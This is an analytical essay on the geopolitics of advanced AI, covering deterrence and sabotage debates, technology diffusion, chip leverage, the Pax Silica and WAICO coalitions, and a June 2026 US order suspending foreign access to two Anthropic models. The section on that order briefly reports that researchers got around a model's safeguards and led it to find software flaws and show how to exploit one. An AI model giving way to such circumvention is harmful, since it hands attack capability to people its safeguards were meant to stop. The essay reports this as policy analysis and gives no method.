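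Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid. Even a state that refused to stop would have to spend money protecting its project, and other states would learn about its intentions from its refusal.

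They are right that the incentive for sabotage exists with or without their proposal, but that doesn't mean threatening sabotage would make the rivalry safer. The comparison with cyber deterrence is also too favorable to their proposal, because an attack on the power grid is obvious once the lights go out, while an AI breakthrough may not be.

MIRI asked in 2025 why the United States and China were not already threatening each other's AI projects, if Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was the natural state of affairs. AI has automated much more research since then, yet in 2026 the two governments set up an incident channel and made no public threats of sabotage. Beijing may not think superintelligence is close, or covert sabotage may have gone unnoticed. There is little evidence so far that the threat of sabotage restrains either country.

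### Why fear of a lead can be dangerous without one

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes, which may be wrong. Suppose China's leaders expect a decisive US lead to do China 100 units of harm, and a war that would certainly prevent it to do 30. They have reason to attack if they think the probability that the United States will soon gain such a lead is above 30%, even if the true probability is zero. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues similarly, without the numbers, that rivals may be tempted into preventive conflict while it remains deeply uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible.

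Something like this may have happened in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a first strike, and from 1981 they had their spies look for signs of one. In November 1983, during an exercise called Able Archer, NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but NATO was not planning an attack.

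Fear can also do harm without leading to a deliberate attack. A state that doubts its missiles would survive a strike can move its launchers faster, let junior officers order a launch, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. These steps make retaliation more certain, but they also make an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that countries with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. China has more reason to take such risks because its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States.

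Human control over launch decisions, which the two countries have affirmed, would prevent only some of these accidents. A person with five minutes to act on a false warning from an AI system has only limited control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear powers have not agreed on what keeping a human in the loop means.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about claiming that whoever develops advanced AI first will gain a wonder weapon. Such claims may help win money from Congress, but Chinese officials hear them too. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI advances instead of relying on being first. A country has less reason to start a war over its rival's lead if it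 expects to survive that lead.

China would be less likely to attack if it were confident that its nuclear forces could survive an American lead in AI. But the American policy of limiting damage in a nuclear war involves being able to destroy as many of those forces as possible. If AI makes them easier to find, Washington will have to choose between using that advantage and reassuring China that it won't.

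## How AI leadership could shape rules, alliances and markets

A country can gain influence from AI without threatening anyone. Foreign companies may come to depend on its models, foreign engineers may work to its technical standards, and foreign governments may want its chips and loans enough to follow its lead on other matters. According to the White House's AI Action Plan, these benefits will go to whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem. History gives this idea some support, but it also suggests that using a technology widely at home can matter more than inventing it.

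### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if another country invented it. Such a technology, like electricity, has uses in almost every industry, but its main effect on growth comes late because companies first have to redesign their work around it. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half twenty years later.

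Ding thinks skills largely determine which country spreads a technology fastest. A breakthrough may need only a few outstanding scientists, but thousands of companies can adopt it only if they can hire ordinary engineers who understand it. He tests the argument on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain, 1780–1840.** Many accounts of Britain's rise centre on cotton, its fastest-growing industry. Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread slowly from one trade to another. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt machines.
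- **The United States, 1870–1914.** Germany made almost 90% of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913 and was strong in electrical equipment, yet the United States became the leading economy. American makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles adopted machine tools that produced interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers.
- **Japan and the United States, 1960–2000.** Japanese companies had about half of the world's chip market in the late 1980s, and many people expected Japan's economy to overtake America's. It never did. American businesses took up computers more widely, with help from universities that had expanded computer science.

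George Modelski and William Thompson made the opposing case in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They argued that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. It earns monopoly profits until others can imitate it, and those profits pay for its armed forces and influence abroad. By this logic, today's leading sectors would be advanced chips and frontier models, and a government should guard them closely. If Ding is right, it should worry more about whether hospitals, factories and small firms can find people who know how to use AI.

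Germany and Japan fit the leading-sector theory poorly, since each dominated new industries without becoming the leading power. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge home market, plentiful resources and many immigrants.

AI may also differ from the technologies Ding studied. People can use a chatbot in plain language, and a model can write much of the software a company needs to adopt AI, so a shortage of engineers may matter less than it did with machine tools. Wide use at home also does not protect a country from a chokepoint, because it could put AI in every factory and still depend on a rival for the chips.

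Ding's mechanism is also slow. If wider use of AI made China's economy grow half a percentage point faster than America's every year, China's economy would grow about 22% relative to America's in 40 years (1.005⁴⁰ ≈ 1.22). A decisive strategic advantage, if one is possible, would matter much sooner.

### Which country uses AI more

Ding doubted in 2023 that China was good at spreading technology. Using indicators from the Global Innovation Index, he found that China ranked on average about 14th in the world for its capacity to innovate but about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. He also counted 159 universities in the United States with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI venue, but only 29 in China.

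More recent figures give a less consistent picture:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, second half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 28% | 16% |
| People using generative AI, December 2025 (China Internet Network Information Center) | Not covered | 43%, or about 600 million |
| New industrial robots, 2024 (International Federation of Robotics) | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |

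The two figures for China are hard to reconcile. Microsoft estimates usage from its own products and adjusts for the devices people own, a method that probably misses many Chinese people who use domestic apps on their phones. The Chinese agency's survey can count somebody who tried a chatbot once. China may be ahead or behind in everyday use, depending on the source.

Companies' use of AI matters more to Ding's argument than the number of chatbot users. About 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau at the start of 2026 that they used AI in some part of their business. China has no closely comparable survey, and its government's target of 70% adoption by 2027 is a much looser standard because it covers smart devices and agents. China leads on the robot figures, but many industrial robots only repeat fixed movements and contain little AI.

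A country that uses AI widely can gain more from it than a country with better models. Suppose American AI raises output by 12% wherever people use it and Chinese AI raises it by 8%. If 20% of the American economy uses AI and 40% of China's does, output rises by 2.4% in the United States and 3.2% in China. If Chinese developers stayed only months behind, they would also match any given American model within a year or so. The United States would need much longer to match China's wider use of AI, because that requires changing how a whole economy works.

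### How dependence turns into influence

Sales abroad are a separate source of power. They bring in revenue, and they also give the seller's government something it can threaten to take away. How much the threat is worth depends on what the customer would use instead. Let a be the customer's monthly gain from the best product, b its gain from the best substitute, T the number of months the cut-off lasts, and S the one-off cost of switching. The customer then loses

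L = (a − b)T + S

Leverage over chips is usually stronger than leverage over models because chips are harder to replace. If a bank gains 100 a month from a frontier model and could gain 90 from a slightly older one, being cut off from the frontier model loses it only 10 a month, plus the trouble of switching. A company that wants to train large models but can't find comparable chips loses nearly everything it hoped to gain. Leverage over cloud services falls in between, since other suppliers exist but moving years of data and software to them is difficult.

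Technical standards give a country influence that outlasts any one product. Some come from formal bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where each member state has one vote. A Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led it from 2015 to 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, succeeded him. Others come from companies, such as the protocol for connecting models to outside software and data that Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months, without negotiations between governments. A country with leading developers has an advantage in setting company standards, but anyone may use an open protocol, so the developer's home government has little to withhold.

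Development finance determines what technology poorer countries can afford. Chinese state banks have lent governments money to buy telecoms networks from Huawei and ZTE, and a country that already has a Huawei network may find it easiest to buy its data centres from Huawei too. The loan matters as much as the equipment, because a ministry cannot buy an American system it can't afford, even if it is better.

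The founders of a new institution have a chance to set its agenda before others join. At Bretton Woods, the United States had the wealth to attract members and a draft agreement that suited its interests. Since December 2025, China and the United States have each founded a group for AI, and the two groups have very different members.

### American export packages and Pax Silica

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote the packages of American AI that the Action Plan had proposed selling to allies. Each package includes everything needed for a working system, including data storage and security, so a foreign government can buy it all from one group of companies. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains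 that designated packages may get priority in export licensing, help from American diplomats and referrals for federal loans. The licensing priority is useful mainly because Washington controls chip exports.

The International Trade Administration (2026) reported that companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026. This shows American companies want the government's help, but it is weak evidence of foreign demand. The Commerce Department still had to choose among the applications, and any package it designated would then need buyers.

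The other main programme, Pax Silica, is a coalition that coordinates supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026 and 35 countries backing a separate statement on AI opportunities.

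That statement comes closest to a set of rules. Its signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI systems together, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. Because the statement is not a treaty, a government that later passed a strict AI law would break only a political commitment.

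In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean lists the usual criticisms of the coalition: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it omits Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best-placed group for the job. Its strength lies in its members and partners, which include most of the countries that make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines. But several of them cooperated with American export controls before Pax Silica existed, so the declaration may have added little to what Washington could already ask of them.

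### China's open models and its new organisation

China competes abroad with open-weight models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads on the platform Hugging Face and American developers for about 16%, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek was also popular in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable.

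Free Chinese models spread easily, but Beijing has little power to cut off their users, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides. Beijing could still stop developers from publishing the next version, and users who had built their products around the model would then have to switch or fall behind. Chinese models can also carry Chinese censorship abroad, although users can retrain a downloaded model to remove much of it.

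Users of open models still need compute. Most users of Kimi K3, for example, have to rent chips to run it. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A ministry in Nairobi could well end up running a Chinese model on American chips in a data centre it does not own.

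China has proposed rules for AI as well as building models. The 13 points of its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 include sharing infrastructure, supporting open-source communities and writing standards through existing international bodies. On the day the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more followed within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

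| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| First signatures | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | 25 signatories by August 2026 | 38 founding members by November 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | International agreement that members ratify |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains and shared investment | Training, access to AI and common standards |
| Typical member | Rich or middle-income country, often with a role in making chips | Developing country in Asia, Africa or Latin America |

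WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC, a telecoms organisation of post-Soviet states. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses, as CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) notes. If Ding is right about skills, the courses could matter more than the standards, though 5,000 places are very few for dozens of countries.

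According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. By ordinary population figures, their share is nearer 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The members have many votes at the United Nations but few advanced chip factories outside China. SESEC asks whether the organisation will lead to genuine pluralism or simply to the adoption of Chinese standards. It is too early to tell, because only one founder had ratified the organisation as of early November and it has not had time to set standards.

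### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The clearest case of AI leverage so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable was the public version, released three days earlier, and Mythos was a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Chow (2026) called the order the first export control on specific AI models in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*.

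Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, though its older models stayed available. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

The government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order briefly denied allies a capability that they could get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check.

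Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models.

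Allied governments complained, mostly in mild terms. A European Commission spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned the decision outright in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off foreigners was becoming normal practice.

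President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the Group of Seven leaders in Evian that week, looked for a way to get the models to "trusted partners". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he discussed the options with Dario Amodei and planned meetings with executives from Meta and OpenAI. There is no public evidence that access returned sooner because of his efforts.

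By the formula above, most customers probably lost little, because they could switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5 within hours and the cut-off lasted less than three weeks. Washington also made no demand of its allies, so the cut-off was not coercion in the usual sense. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026)).

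But foreign governments learned that they could lose access to a leading American model because of one letter, on a Friday evening and without notice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that such control may increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Europe's first big step afterwards was instead towards closer ties with the United States. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the EU in late June, while the curbs were still in force. Officials had surely prepared the signature before 12 June, and chips are a separate matter from models. Still, if the cut-off had badly damaged trust, the EU could easily have shown it by delaying the ceremony.

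### Hedging, buying from both sides and building at home

Most countries do not have to accept everything either power offers. They can join both American-led and Chinese-led groups, mix the two countries' technology, or pay to develop their own.

The United Arab Emirates has moved closest to Washington while keeping some Chinese technology. Its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and in 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system for meeting Pax Silica's compliance demands, according to Middle East AI News. Washington later relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Control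 over chips seems to have helped Washington win political support, although the Emirates had other reasons to take a side in a nearby war.

Even so, a university in Abu Dhabi built its reasoning model K2 Think in 2025 on Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba, and ran it on American chips. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the Emirates used AI in late 2025, the highest share in its ranking. The Emirates invented little of the technology they use, so they are a good small-scale test of Ding's argument. Their neighbour Oman joined WAICO.

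Southeast Asia is more divided. Singapore and the Philippines are the only countries there to have signed Pax Silica, according to the Asia Society (2026). Seven of the region's eleven states signed the WAICO agreement, including Indonesia and Malaysia at the ceremony and Vietnam and Brunei two weeks later. Five countries signed on that later day, with China's assistant foreign minister present, according to Fudan University.

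Singapore has explained its position most openly. Its digital minister told parliament on 9 September that China had invited the country to join WAICO and that the government would consider it. She added that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful (MDDI, 2026). Singapore already holds a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China. In 2025, its national AI programme switched from American models to China's Qwen as the base for a model of the region's languages.

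Singapore's founding membership of Pax Silica, the American group, has given it limited protection. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore as well as Indonesia and Malaysia, which had joined WAICO. Washington evidently gave more weight to the risk of smuggling than to which declaration a country had signed.

Joining can also lead to disputes over sovereignty. The Philippines plans a large industrial zone under Pax Silica. In May, the head of the agency in charge of the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity. He said Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said Washington only wanted legal certainty for investors.

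In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day. The government may simply have had no firm plan, but it may also have been responding to American pressure. A week earlier, American officials had warned companies around the world about using those chips.

Europe has the most money to build its own AI but starts far behind. The EU gets more than 80% of its digital technology from outside the bloc, and the French company Mistral is its only developer near the frontier. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the Commission proposed a package of laws to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission estimated the investment needed at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud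 contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Nolan quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra calling the package "very feeble".

Europeans also disagree about what independence requires. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that digital sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency, according to The Decoder. Sandra Wachter of Oxford would rather Europe build smaller, cheaper models than try to match American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. His plan would address the largest shortage, computing power, but the participating countries would still have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

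Europe has bargaining power of its own through ASML, though the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens that power. The EU can also write rules without leading in AI, because its AI Act applies to any company that wants to sell there, and a market of 450 million people gives foreign developers a strong reason to comply. The Act is the best counterexample to the claim that whoever builds the best models will write the rules, although the EU may yet loosen it under American pressure.

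### Competing forecasts of the future order

Supporters of American primacy expect the United States to keep its lead in chips and models, and other countries to build on American technology. The White House plan is based on this hope. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the lead and then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. This resembles the bargain of 1944 more than it resembles conquest. It requires the coalition to be a dependable supplier, and the June order made the United States look less dependable.

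Others expect China to come out ahead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, citing cheap power and lighter regulation. He softened the remark within hours, and he had a commercial interest in selling chips. Kyle Chan, then a researcher at Princeton, had argued in May 2025 that China's strength in manufacturing would make it the dominant power across many technologies. For this forecast to hold in AI, Chinese industry would have to adopt AI faster than American industry, and Huawei would have to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. Faster adoption is plausible, but Huawei looks years away from overcoming the shortage.

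A third group expects two blocs. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the world as facing a choice between a Chinese path of open cooperation and an American path of export controls, as Beijing often does. Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio fears the same outcome and told Fortune he did not want two hegemons each controlling part of the world. Real blocs would require countries to choose, and most have avoided choosing. Kazakhstan, for example, signed both Pax Silica and the WAICO agreement.

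The Tsinghua University scholar Yan Xuetong predicted in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that there would be two dominant powers, but that most other states would side with one on some issues and with its rival on others. Singapore and the Emirates fit this description well.

Finally, power might spread among many states and companies. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (2021) that large technology companies had begun to act as independent powers. Macron's talks with Amodei in Evian fit that view, since he was negotiating with a chief executive over access to a strategic technology. But Amodei's company had switched off its best products within hours of receiving a letter from its own government. Power looks more likely to spread among states than to companies, provided that open models stay close to the frontier and more countries can get the chips to run them.

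| Forecast | What has to be true | Main difficulty by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American primacy | The lead lasts, and other countries trust American suppliers | The June curbs showed that access can end without notice |
| Chinese primacy | China spreads AI faster at home and makes enough advanced chips | Huawei cannot meet demand, and its chips trail Nvidia's |
| Two blocs | Each side can make its partners give up the other's technology | Many countries use both, and Pax Silica binds nobody |
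| Dispersed power | Open models remain good enough, and compute becomes widely available | The United States and China control about 90% of AI compute |

Each of these forecasts could be right about a different part of the technology. Hardware favours American primacy for now, while open-weight models favour dispersal. Chip licences are the most likely cause of real blocs, because Washington can use them to make a data centre choose between American chips and large Chinese customers. November's remote-access rule already pushes large operators towards that choice, which a declaration cannot force.
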